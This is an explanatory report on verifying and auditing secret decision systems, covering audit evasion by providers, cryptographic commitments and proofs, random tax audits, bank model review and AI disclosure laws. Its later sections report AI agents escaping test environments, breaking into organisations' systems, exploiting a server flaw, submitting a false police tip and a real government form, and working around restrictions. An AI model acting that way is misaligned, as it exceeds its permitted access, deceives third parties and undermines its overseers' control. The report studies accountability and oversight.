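A provider that knows it is being audited can give the auditor different answers from those its system gives in real use. Godinot and colleagues calculated how likely an auditor would be to notice. They trained models on data about credit card customers, American defendants and social media posts, and assumed that the provider wanted to hide half of the gap between two groups. For some cases, the auditor had independently learned the system's real output and could compare it with the provider's answer.

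Across seven comparisons, an auditor's chance of catching the provider ranged from 1.5% to 68% with 50 check cases and never exceeded 11% with five. The chance was lowest in the comparison where the smaller group made up 8% of the cases, so auditors may be easiest to fool about the minorities that audits are often meant to protect. These figures are calculated for a provider that cheats as efficiently as possible, and a less efficient one would be easier to catch.

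Casper and colleagues warned in 2024 that developers who know the tests can change a system's outputs on them without fixing the underlying flaws. The newer figures support this warning. Access to the parameters does not fully solve the problem either, because an auditor must still confirm that the file it receives is the one in use. Some cryptographic techniques make it harder for a provider to tailor its answers to the auditor.

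The hospitals that tested Epic's sepsis model largely avoided the problem because they used scores the software had produced for real patients during routine care. An auditor of a benefits system could do the same with a random sample of past decisions, provided the agency recorded them before it knew which ones the auditor would check and could not edit them afterwards.

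## Can a system be shown to work without being published?

An agency can prove that it hasn't changed a secret rule or a record of past decisions if it earlier published a short code computed from that rule or record. Cryptographers call the code a commitment. It is typically 32 characters long, however much data it was computed from. Coin Center, an American cryptocurrency policy group, compares it to a sealed envelope in *How can Cryptographic Proofs Provide a Guarantee of Financial Solvency?*

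### Sealing a rule in advance

One common way to make a commitment uses a hash function, which turns any file into a short code and gives a completely different code if a single character of the file changes. The operator adds a long random number r to its rule and publishes

c = H(rule, r)

Nobody can work backwards from the published code c to the rule. Without the random number r, someone who suspected that the rule was one of a thousand likely formulas could hash them all and see which one matched. The operator can later show the rule and r to a judge, who recomputes the code. If the result matches c, the operator must have had exactly this rule when it published c, because finding a second rule with the same code is practically impossible.

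Joshua Kroll and his co-authors used commitments in *Accountable Algorithms* (2016) to achieve what they call procedural regularity, in which the operator announces in advance that it has a fixed rule and then applies that rule in every case. The operator can't invent a new rule afterwards to justify a decision it made for other reasons.

Making a commitment takes almost no effort, and it could help outsiders tell whether a rule has changed. If a hospital had to publish a new commitment whenever it changed its sepsis model or threshold, and alerts rose without one, patients would know that a rule change was not the cause. But that works only if the hospital uses the model it committed to, which a commitment alone doesn't prove. A trusted reviewer would have to inspect the committed model and rerun some past decisions.

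Commitments can also protect random checks. An agency that claims to pick cases by chance might skip the embarrassing ones. To rule that out, it can commit to a secret number, wait for a public lottery draw, and then select cases using both numbers. The agency can't steer the result because it fixed its number before the draw, and claimants can't predict the result because they don't know the agency's number.

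### Proving a decision without showing the weights

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party prove to another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose a fraud rule adds *a* points to a claim's score for each past overpayment and *b* points for each recent change of address, and flags the claim if the total is at least *t*. The agency keeps all three numbers secret: *a* = 4, *b* = 1 and *t* = 8. A claimant with two overpayments and three changes of address scores 11, so the rule flags her claim. She wants proof that the rule the agency committed to does flag it.

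For this the agency needs a kind of commitment that allows arithmetic on sealed values. It seals a value v as

C(v) = gᵛhʳ

where r is a fresh random number, and g and h are public numbers chosen so that nobody knows how to write one as a power of the other. (All the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a very large prime.) Since r is random, C(v) reveals nothing about v. Multiplying two commitments adds the values inside them, because the exponents add. The proof then has five steps:

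1. The agency publishes C(a), C(b) and C(t) before it makes any decisions.
2. The claimant computes C(a)² × C(b)³ ÷ C(t). This is a commitment to 2a + 3b − t, the amount by which her score exceeds the threshold. She can't see that the amount is 3.
3. The agency writes the amount in binary, as 1 + (2 × 1) + (4 × 0), and sends her a separate commitment to each of the three digits.
4. She multiplies the first digit's commitment by the square of the second and the fourth power of the third. The result should equal her own from step 2. (The agency picks the random numbers so that they match too.)
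5. The agency proves that each digit is 0 or 1, without revealing which. The amount must then be between 0 and 7, so her score reached the threshold.

Step 5 relies on a simple fact. If a digit is 0, its commitment is just hʳ, and if it is 1, dividing the commitment by g leaves hʳ. So the agency has to prove that it knows r for one of those two numbers. To prove that it knows the r behind X = hʳ, it picks a random k and sends hᵏ. The claimant replies with a random challenge e. The agency answers with z = k + er, and she checks that

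hᶻ = hᵏ × Xᵉ

The answer doesn't reveal r, because k is random and hides it. An agency that didn't know r could prepare a fake answer for one value of e, but not for two, because two correct answers with the same k would let it calculate r as (z − z′)/(e − e′). Because the range of possible challenges is enormous, its chance of guessing the right one is negligible.

To hide which digit it has, the agency runs this exchange for both possibilities at once, with two challenges that must add up to the claimant's e. It can choose one challenge in advance and fake that half, but it must answer the other half honestly, and the claimant can't tell which half was faked. Software usually replaces her challenge with a hash of the agency's messages, so anyone can check the proof later.

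*Accountability in the Governance of Machine Learning* proposes a public log of commitments and proofs that would let anyone check that an operator made all its decisions under the same policy. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* describes a similar log for a government that grants access to encrypted data under secret rules, and adds a guarantee that nobody can back-date an entry.

These proofs can't hide what the decisions themselves reveal. Someone who can submit hundreds of applications, like the fraudster with 30 SIM cards, can still find the threshold by trial and error. A proof also doesn't check whether the recorded facts are true. If the agency had wrongly recorded a second overpayment, the claimant would notice in step 2, but a stranger checking a log of sealed facts would not.

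### How long do the proofs take?

Software can turn a neural network into the same kind of arithmetic, but proving a result takes far longer than computing it. The times below come from *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), which collects results for several systems; *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), which measured one system, zkLLM; and *DiFR* (2025), which reviews proving times for language models.

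| Model | Parameters | What the proof covers | Time to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 15 million | One image | 2.2 seconds |
| Llama-3 8B, a language model | 8 billion | One token (a word or part of one) | 150 seconds |
| Llama-2-7B | 7 billion | One run of the model | 388 seconds |
| Llama-2-13B | 13 billion | One run of the model | 803 seconds |

An earlier system needed 88 seconds for VGG-16. Proofs for long texts still take too long to be practical. *DiFR* repeats an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer from the 13-billion-parameter model would take about 18 days if every token needed its own proof.

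*Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) presents a framework that keeps the proof the same size however large the model is, and that can handle DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. Checking the proof therefore takes little computation, but the operator's main computational burden is producing it.

Fraud and credit rules are usually much smaller than VGG-16. The French benefits agency scores 13.8 million households a month using two formulas with 28 variables in total. Even if each proof took 2.2 seconds, as it does for VGG-16, about a dozen machines could prove every score each month, and formulas this short should take far less time.

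*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a faster method that gives up some secrecy. The operator commits to all the numbers a model computes during a run, which takes 5.8 milliseconds, and then reveals only the few that a checker asks for. Checking takes 12 milliseconds, compared with 2.4 seconds for zkLLM. But the operator has to reveal the model's weights along the path being checked, which a vendor that fears copying might refuse to do. The method also relies on an assumption about how different models' internal values can be told apart, rather than on standard cryptography.

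Operators can also prove how they trained a model. Researchers have done this for logistic regression, the type of model the French agency uses, according to their summary on the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's site. They call it a first step and say it lets an auditor ask questions that would normally require inside access. If DWP's advances model is a simple formula, the department could prove to everyone that the weight on nationality is zero, instead of relying on a watchdog's assurance. The proof would cover the inputs but not the unequal flag rates.

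### Hiding which answers the auditor will check

A provider that knows which cases an auditor will check can fix only those. Reuters reported in 2025 that Meta had monitored the keywords and celebrity names Japanese regulators used to search its public ad library for scam advertisements. Meta then repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted the scams it found, so the regulators saw a cleaner platform than users did.

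Godinot and colleagues, who cite this case, show that a provider may need to change only a few answers to pass an audit. If an auditor submits 200 cases from each of two groups, and the gap between the groups' approval rates is one percentage point over the limit, the provider can pass by changing two answers.

Their remedy is an "oblivious" audit. The auditor and the provider agree on a long list of cases, and the provider runs its model on all of them and commits to the answers. The auditor then picks some cases at random and fetches their answers by a method called private information retrieval. In principle, the auditor sends one encrypted number for every case on the list, 1 for the case it wants and 0 for the others. The provider multiplies each answer by the matching encrypted number and adds up the results, which this kind of encryption allows without decrypting anything. The total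 is an encrypted copy of the answer the auditor wanted. The provider doesn't learn which answer that was, and the auditor gets no more answers than in an ordinary audit.

This takes very little computing. Once the two sides have set up the system, fetching one answer from a 128-kilobyte database, which can hold about a million yes-or-no answers, takes about a millisecond. Fetching one from an eight-gigabyte database takes 3.6 seconds.

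Using check cases, for which the auditor already knows the system's true output, improves detection to a limited extent. With 50 check cases, the chance of catching a cheating provider ranged from 2.8% to 90%, compared with 1.5% to 68% in an ordinary audit.

Part of that gain depends on how cautious the provider is. A provider that doesn't know which cases count has to aim well below the limit, in case the random draw goes against it. In all seven comparisons, the calculation has the provider erase the whole gap between the groups, compared with half the gap in an ordinary audit. It therefore changes about twice the share of answers, which makes it easier to catch. But the researchers' formula gives a number of changes that is enough to pass reliably, not the minimum needed. A provider willing to risk failing could change fewer answers, which would shrink the auditor's advantage.

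The provider also knows which cases are being audited, so it could use a better model for all of them. The check cases are the main defence against this, and they work only if the provider can't recognise them. A stronger design would let auditors send encrypted cases to the committed model, but running a model on encrypted data is slow and often requires adapting the model. Another option is special hardware that certifies which program it is running, but everyone has to trust the manufacturer.

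### Why a valid proof can hide decay

In the earlier fraud example, the agency's recall fell from 50% to 25% while its rule stayed the same. The agency could have committed to its rule and issued a valid zero-knowledge proof for each of its 100,000 decisions in both years. It could also have proved each year that the rule catches half the frauds in a fixed set of old cases. These proofs would all have been correct without showing that the rule was missing the new kind of fraud.

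Showing that a system works requires fresh outcome labels, which someone has to get by investigating claims. Cryptography can make the resulting figures harder to fake. The agency could commit cryptographically to its list of flagged claims, use a lottery draw to pick 1,000 unflagged ones, and have staff investigate them. It could then prove that its published recall follows from those sealed records. The public would still have to trust the investigators, because a proof about the records can't show that a claim marked as honest was honest.

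Some measures don't need outcome labels. Godinot and colleagues mention a 2025 method that certifies a model's fairness on the data it receives in use. If fairness means similar approval rates for two groups, such certificates could stay current as the population changes, because the operator knows whom it approved. They couldn't show whether those approvals were right.

### Random audits around a secret formula

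The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) keeps its audit-selection formula secret, and it collects fresh labels by auditing a random sample of taxpayers under its National Research Program. Examiners check these returns almost line by line. The programme accounted for about 2% of audited returns for the 2014 tax year, according to *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024).

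The IRS uses the results to improve its selection formulas and to estimate the tax gap, the difference between the tax people owe and what they pay. The Taxpayer Advocate Service (2024), an office within the IRS that represents taxpayers, compares the people the IRS picks to guinea pigs. Even those who have done nothing wrong can lose time and money, and some find the experience distressing.

Elzayn and colleagues, a Stanford-led team, used these audits to study a selection process that they could not publish. They had data on about 148 million returns and 780,000 audits, mainly for 2014. The IRS doesn't record race, so they estimated each taxpayer's probability of being Black from the person's names and neighbourhood. Errors in those estimates could bias the comparison, so they calculated a range that should contain the true gap. They tested the assumptions behind that range by matching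 some taxpayers to records of self-reported race.

The researchers found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. The gap was 0.81 to 1.34 percentage points, implying audit rates of roughly 1.2% to 1.7% for Black taxpayers and 0.4% for others. Much of the difference arose among people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers. Black claimants were 2.9 to 4.4 times as likely to be audited as other claimants, and the gap persisted among people who had underreported similar amounts of tax.

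Ordinary audits couldn't explain why, because they cover only the returns the IRS chose. The researchers used nearly 72,000 random audits to simulate other ways of choosing. They picked Black claimants more often than others when they selected people likely to have overclaimed credits, but less often when they selected for total unpaid tax. With the same number of audits, the second approach would also find more unpaid tax, though each audit would cost more because business income takes longer to check.

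The IRS had said publicly that its main programme for auditing these claimants looks for overclaimed credits. So the most important fact about the rule was public, but nobody could work out the rule's effect without labels from a random sample.

Random audits don't help much if the agency judges its system by some other measure. SIEPR's *IRS disproportionately audits Black taxpayers* traces many of the audits behind the racial gap to the Dependent Database, a program that flags returns and triggers a letter to the taxpayer. Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that some of the program's risk scores had not changed since 2001. The IRS mainly assesses the program by its no-change rate, the share of audits that end with no change to the tax. This rate is one minus precision, so it measures false alarms but not the incorrect returns the program fails to flag.

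The IRS has been testing AI models that help choose which returns go into the random sample, and GAO found the documentation incomplete. The models use tax data from 2014 to 2016, according to MeriTalk's *GAO IRS Must Document Key Components in AI Tax Gap Pilot*. The IRS can choose some returns more often than others if every return has a known chance of selection, because weighting can correct for the difference. A return with a 1 in 1,000 chance, for example, counts as 1,000 returns. But if the models give a new kind of evasion almost no chance, the sample may miss it for the same reason the main formula does. GAO also asked the IRS to document how it will update the selection process as conditions change, and the IRS agreed, according to Accounting Today's *IRS tries to use AI to close tax gap*.

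The labels also arrive slowly. By mid-April 2026, 25 million filers had claimed a new deduction for overtime pay. In *The State of Federal Tax Administration in 2026*, Holtzblatt (2026) told Congress that the deduction would expire at the end of 2028 before lawmakers had reliable data on how many of these claims were correct.

Meanwhile the IRS has fewer people for audits of any kind. It audited 1% of individual returns for 2010 and 0.3% for 2020. One of its divisions paused new examinations from March 2025 until the end of the fiscal year, according to Taxgirl (2026), a tax news site. Journal of Accountancy's *IRS enforcement activity fell despite record tax collections* reports that examination and collection staff fell from 27,217 in autumn 2024 to 17,517 in January 2026. It is unclear how many random audits have gone ahead since the cuts.

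### Confidential review of banks' models

Bank examiners can question a bank about models that its customers and competitors never see. From 2011, their main reference was guidance from two federal regulators. On 17 April 2026, three regulators replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

The new text describes most of what a bank would need to do to catch decay in a model. It recommends comparing the model's outputs with what happened, and checking whether changes in products, clients or markets have made the model less reliable. The people who challenge a model should have the expertise to understand it, enough independence to be objective and enough influence to get it changed. The guidance also acknowledges that vendors may withhold their code or data, but says banks should still compare such models' outputs with outcomes, as American hospitals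 did with Epic's sepsis model.

But banks don't have to follow the guidance. Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for ignoring it, though they can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. They expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. *Model Risk Management* (2026), issued by the OCC, which regulates national banks, also withdrew the agency's 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models.

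The guidance leaves out generative AI and AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. An opinion piece, American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, criticized this for leaving bankers to sort out the risks themselves. By October, examiners were asking banks whether they could track an agent's decisions and shut it down, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). On 4 November the OCC published a framework for examining these systems. It covers how banks test their controls and keep records of what an AI system did, but creates no new requirements, according to National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*.

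### Letting experts in

An operator can also let outside experts examine the system in a secure room and take away only results that someone has cleared for release. This can reveal more than cryptography can, because an expert with the model and fresh outcome labels can measure how much its accuracy has decayed and look for the cause. But the process is slow, and readers can't repeat the work, so they have to trust both the expert and whoever cleared the results.

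The tax study worked in much the same way. The IRS told members of the team how it selects returns, and the Treasury reviewed the results before publication to protect taxpayers' information and the audit process. Two of the authors worked for the IRS and the Treasury. Readers can't tell what the review removed, but the published study includes a finding that embarrassed the IRS.

The investigation at OpenAI's offices showed that access to the building isn't enough if investigators can't access the system. The Stanford-led team had the audit records it needed, but confidentiality limited how far it could examine the IRS's actual model.

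Reviewers can leak secrets too. The OCC's *Examinations* (2026) announces a July 2026 joint statement by the three bank regulators on how examiners should handle highly sensitive information. A bank may reasonably ask for such protection before handing over a fraud model.

### What if the reviewer is weak or too friendly?

Closed review is only as good as the reviewer, and the public can't see when a reviewer cuts corners. Staff shortages are easier to document. TIGTA, the inspector general that oversees the IRS, recommended in *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025) that the agency correct any drift in its audit-selection models. The IRS agreed, subject to staffing. Its research and analytics group has since reported losing 63 people who worked on AI, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). TIGTA has also lost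 staff, according to its own *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026).

A reviewer may also be reluctant to upset the organisation it reviews, or lack the power to do so. This may be why the regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac never refitted its formula. In autumn 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren urged bank regulators to drop recent policies that limit examiners' enforcement powers, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*. Her argument was about cyberattacks, but an examiner who finds a decayed credit model would need those powers too.

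One remedy is to publish the questions even if the answers stay secret. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that state agencies supervise about 79% of American banks, and that in September 2026 their umbrella group released a list of the questions examiners may ask about AI and the documents they may request. Outsiders can now at least check whether examiners are supposed to ask for error rates. But banks can prepare for published questions, so examiners should be free to choose which cases they test.

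Reviewers can also publish summaries. GAO reported that some of the IRS's risk scores dated from 2001 but did not publish the scores themselves. The date gave Congress a good reason to ask whether the scores still worked, and it probably wouldn't help anyone cheat.

Rotating reviewers would make it harder for them to grow close to an operator. American law already requires the lead partner auditing a listed company's accounts to step aside after five years. But each new reviewer would have to learn a complicated system from scratch. Commitments could help, because the new reviewer could rerun the old tests on the same sealed model and data and check whether the results match the previous reviewer's.

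A duty to report error rates every year would depend least on the reviewer's courage, but the operator could still choose a flattering measure. A 1993 law requires federal agencies to measure their performance and set yearly targets, yet Holtzblatt explains that the IRS's main measure of how many calls it answered left out 11 million calls in the 2025 filing season, about 30% of the total. The IRS replaced that measure with new ones in 2026 but did not release past figures for them, so nobody outside the agency can tell whether the service has improved. A fraud agency could similarly hide a fall in recall by changing its definition of fraud, unless it had to recalculate earlier years under the new definition.

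## What do AI laws require to be disclosed, and to whom?

The main AI laws in Europe and the United States require operators to disclose information, with most of the detail going to regulators, but don't make them publish a yearly error rate. The broadest is the European Union's AI Act, which AGORA's *EU AI Act* (2024) reproduces in full. Its main disclosure duties cover systems it classes as high-risk, including those public authorities use to decide who gets benefits and those lenders use to score people's credit. The high-risk list leaves out systems for detecting financial fraud, and the Act's preamble also excludes models that calculate how much capital banks must hold. CNAF's score, which only picks files for staff to check, is a borderline case.

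| Who receives it | What the Act requires for a high-risk system | Would it expose a decaying rule? |
|---|---|---|
| The public | A register entry, usually with the instructions for use | No, but it may give the accuracy expected at the start |
| The person affected | Notice that a system is in use, and an explanation on request | No |
| The customer | Instructions with the expected accuracy and known limits | Yes, if the customer measures its own results |
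| The regulator | Documentation, logs, development data and incident reports | Yes, if someone has collected fresh outcome labels |

### From the log to the incident report

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to log events automatically throughout its life. The builder and the operator must each keep the logs they control for at least six months. Six months may be too short to learn whether the decisions were right. Consumer lenders usually wait at least a year to see which borrowers default, so a lender that kept its logs for only six months would delete its predictions before it could check them. Other laws often require lenders to keep records longer, though.

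Article 11 of the EU AI Act requires technical documentation, which regulators can request for ten years. It covers how the system works, where its training data came from, how accurate it is for particular groups, and what the builder has changed since launch. A regulator could learn from it that a formula rests on ten-year-old data. That would be a good reason to test the formula, but it wouldn't show that the formula had failed.

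Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires builders to give customers instructions for use. These must state the system's expected accuracy, how the builder measured it, and any foreseeable circumstances that might reduce it. A customer can check those figures against its own results, as Michigan Medicine did with Epic's sepsis model, but an agency that builds its own system has no customer to do this.

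Article 72 comes closest to a duty to look for decay. The builder must collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, to check that it still meets the Act's requirements, including an appropriate and consistent level of accuracy. But the article doesn't require anyone to check cases the system didn't flag. In the earlier fraud example, the agency could have filed a monitoring report each year showing a steady precision of 50% while the system's recall halved.

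The details of the monitoring plan could close that gap. The Act originally required the European Commission, the EU's executive, to set a mandatory template for these plans. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, replaced that requirement with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. If the template includes a random audit sample, builders will at least have to decide whether to leave the sample out.

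Builders must report serious incidents to a national regulator under Article 73, normally within 15 days of learning of them. A serious incident is one that leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. A gradual decline in a system's accuracy will rarely produce such an event. When the share of fraud that a rule catches falls from 50% to 25%, the agency loses money on thousands of claims, none of which looks like a serious incident.

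### The exemption for unchanged systems

None of these duties yet affects high-risk systems in practice. The 2026 amendments moved the start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as benefits and credit. For AI in regulated products, such as many medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. The rules that define a high-risk system also take effect on those dates, so the monitoring and incident duties do not apply to any system until then.

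Even then, the Act will not cover a system already in use unless its design changes significantly after the start date. If a lender launches a credit model in November 2027 and never alters it, the model could lose accuracy for ten years without the Act requiring the lender or the builder to give anyone a monitoring report. The exemption also covers new copies of the same model, provided the first copy went on sale or into use before the start date.

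Systems intended for public authorities get a limited version of this exemption. Their builders and operators must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not the design changes. CNAF plans to keep its 2026 model unchanged for several years, so this deadline could matter if the model counts as high-risk.

The exemption reasonably spares companies from redesigning products they sold lawfully. But it gives the lender a reason not to repair an old rule, since a large enough repair would trigger all the duties at once. It's unclear whether refitting the weights on new data, with the same variables, would count as a significant change in design. If it doesn't, the lender can at least keep the model current without losing the exemption.

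### What the register leaves out

Builders must enter most listed high-risk systems in a public, searchable EU database. Each entry describes the system's purpose, its inputs and, briefly, how it works. It also includes the instructions for use, which state the expected accuracy and so give the public a baseline. Public authorities must also register their use of a system, so the database should make it harder to hide that a system exists.

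Systems for policing, migration and border control go into a restricted section of the EU database. *Article 49, EU AI Act* limits access to the Commission and certain national authorities. The restricted entries omit the instructions and the description of inputs and operating logic, so an authority that wants those has to ask for them.

The Act lets builders decide, under certain conditions, that a system on the high-risk list poses no significant risk. They must still register the system, but since the amendments they no longer have to include a summary of their reasons. The European Union justified this change as a way to cut costs without weakening protection. Regulators can still request the full assessment, but outsiders who suspect that a builder has misclassified its system now have less information to judge by.

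Regulators can see much more than the register contains. Under Article 74 they get the documentation and the data used to train and test a system. They can also demand the source code, but only if they need it and have exhausted other ways of checking. Leaving the code until last suits detecting decay, because regulators can learn more about it from results in real cases than from code. Bodies that protect fundamental rights can get documentation through the regulator. An equality body could seek the kind of counts that showed indirect discrimination in the Dutch childcare benefit system this way.

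*Article 78* requires regulators to keep trade secrets and source code confidential, except where EU trade secrets law allows disclosure, such as to reveal wrongdoing in the public interest. DATUREX's *Art. 78 AI Act* shows that the duty also protects inspections, audits and national security. Regulators may ask only for data they strictly need, and must delete it when they no longer need it. That reduces the damage from a leak, but a regulator that deletes old results can't compare them with new ones unless the builder kept a copy.

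### The Commission's first inquiries

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots. Builders must document these models for regulators and for companies that build on them, and must publish a summary of the training data. Builders of the most capable models must also test them, reduce the risk of large-scale harm and report serious incidents.

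The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, restrict its sale, and fine the builder 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The July amendments gave the office more powers over systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The office can order access to the system, inspect premises in the EU, and make the company preserve records.

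Two incidents soon tested this regime. In July OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. Anthropic then disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during security tests. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* explains that an error in setting up the test environment had left Claude connected to the real internet. Both companies told the Commission before they told the public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

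Euronews's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the AI Office judged the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient and sent formal requests for information. It sent more questions on 6 November. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said this was because the Commission had received incident reports but had no overall view, and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing.

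The companies replied on 24 November. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission plans to open formal investigations in December, or possibly January.

The companies may have a defence, because the Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Barry Scannell, a lawyer quoted in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), says the Act clearly doesn't cover such work and that its drafters never imagined agents escaping from tests. A Commission official answered that the Act doesn't apply during testing but does once a model escapes and affects the EU market.

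Both sides have support in the text. The exemption for testing before release is broad, but Article 55 requires builders of the most capable models to reduce risks that stem from their development, which would be hard to do without attention to testing. The facts may also differ between the models Anthropic named, which were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an unreleased research model. If customers could already use one of them when the incident happened, the exemption fits that case poorly.

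Under the official's interpretation, the Commission could act against an escape but would still have no right to see the tests beforehand. A company that tested carelessly would have no obligation to the Commission if no escape occurred.

### American laws and demands

Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has required the largest developers of the most powerful models to publish their safety frameworks. Developers may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full text for five years. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, and an investigator can later check whether the reason was genuine. DWP's register entry, which gives one exemption for nearly everything it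 withholds, would be more useful under a similar rule.

Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. These reports are exempt from public records requests, though the state will publish anonymised summaries. New York has passed a similar law with a 72-hour limit, due to take effect in January 2027. Neither law would expose a decaying credit or fraud rule, because both deal with catastrophic risks from the most advanced models.

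There is no general federal law of this kind, so the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has relied on its existing power to investigate unfair or deceptive business practices. On 14 October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands for documents about safety incidents, according to an Axios report cited by Bot Mutiny. The FTC can learn a great deal from such demands, but companies' answers are generally confidential, and the agency must already suspect that something is wrong before it makes a demand.

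Three proposals in Congress, none of which is law, would go further, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft called the SAFE AI Act would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act would also place government evaluators inside AI companies. An evaluator who can read test records as they arrive doesn't have to wait for the company to notice a problem, but may become too friendly with its staff by working there every day.

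American agencies can also change their own decision software without telling the public. *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* (Talbert, 2026) describes how the immigration enforcement agency changed a tool that assesses detainees so that it could no longer recommend release. One study estimated that this halved the number of releases. Talbert wants agencies to disclose the design features that limit officials' choices, but doesn't ask for source code. He also wants agencies to consider consulting the public before changing those features in ways that significantly affect outcomes.

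Such notices would help outsiders tell whether results changed because the software changed or because conditions did. But Talbert's proposal, like the EU's exemption for old systems, depends on whether the design changes, so an agency would have nothing to announce if its tool became less accurate because it was never updated.

### Four agencies out of 23

Duties to disclose also fail when agencies don't carry them out. Australia's freedom of information law requires government agencies to publish details of their decision-making powers and the rules they use. In October 2025 the country's Information Commissioner checked the websites of 23 agencies that had legal authority to automate decisions. Mondaq reports the results:

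| What the agency's published information said | Share of agencies |
|---|---|
| It uses automated decision-making | 17% |
| It mentions automated decision-making but doesn't confirm using it | 39% |
| Nothing about automated decision-making | 43% |

The counts are therefore four, nine and ten agencies. None had published a policy on when and how it automates decisions. Some of the agencies that disclosed no automation may have had none to report, since the law allowed them to automate decisions but didn't require it, but readers of their websites couldn't tell. All 23 had met the scheme's basic requirement to publish information, so a regulator that checked only whether the right page existed would have passed them all.

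According to Mondaq, from 10 December 2026 agencies and many businesses in Australia must also say in their privacy policies if they use software to make or strongly influence decisions that significantly affect people. They must name the kinds of decision and personal information involved. This should answer the question that 19 of the 23 agencies left open, but it won't show how often the decisions are wrong.

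### The false tip that took 72 days to find

On 18 July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5 told Philadelphia police that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, and one page had a form for tips. The model's instructions barred it from logging in or sharing personal information, but not from submitting forms. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, the model wrote that the sender remembered seeing someone who matched the description, although the page didn't describe a suspect.

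Anthropic found the submission on 28 September, 72 days after it was made. It told the police on 7 October and published a report on 9 October. The police then searched their records and found the tip, which their system had marked as spam and never passed to investigators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026). The police called the delay unacceptable.

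A shorter reporting deadline would have made little difference, because nearly all of the delay came before anyone noticed the tip, even though Anthropic had a transcript of what the model did. The EU's 15-day limit starts when the company learns of an incident, and Anthropic told the police nine days after it found the tip. The tip would probably not count as a serious incident in Europe or a critical one in California, because it injured nobody.

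The same thing had happened with the earlier break-ins. The first was in April, but Anthropic didn't begin reviewing its transcripts until 23 July, the day it stopped its cybersecurity tests. Logs are useful only if someone examines them, and a duty to keep logs doesn't set a deadline for doing so.

The October report described other cases. In one, a model found a flaw in a university's server and used it to run commands there. In another, a model submitted a real government form after its practice copy failed to load. Anthropic withheld the names of most of the organisations, at their request, to protect their systems. The report still disclosed a pattern that Anthropic calls "persistence", in which the models tended to work around restrictions when they couldn't finish a task. Anthropic cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations and said it was changing its training.

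Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that an FTC spokesman said companies must disclose such incidents immediately and that this was "not optional". But a company can't disclose an incident until it has found it.

Outsiders could help investigate, but their access depends largely on what the company agrees to. After the break-ins, Anthropic signed an initial eight-week agreement with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR can read transcripts from before and after the incidents, and Anthropic employees may share confidential information with its investigators. This access is far broader than that of OpenAI's outside investigators, who could pursue only seven questions, but another company could refuse to grant it.

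### Are wider duties worth the cost?

The European Union gave cost as a main reason for delaying its AI rules. Technical standards were late, many countries hadn't set up their regulators, and companies would have had to spend heavily to meet requirements that nobody had yet explained in detail. This is a good argument for delaying complicated documentation, but a weaker one against publishing a few figures that many operators already have, such as how many cases a decision rule flagged and how many of those flags were right.

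Random checks on unflagged cases cost money, which makes them difficult for small operators. In the fraud example, a sample of 100 claims was too small to reveal the drop in recall, and a small lender might not be able to afford 1,000. If 20 lenders use the same vendor's model, each could contribute 50 cases and the vendor could combine them. But the result would be an average, which could hide poor performance on one lender's customers.

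Companies also worry about leaks. A regulator that collects documentation from every bank and AI company becomes an attractive target for hackers, and confidentiality rules can't undo a theft. The risk would be lower if the regulator inspected the most sensitive material on the company's premises instead of collecting it.

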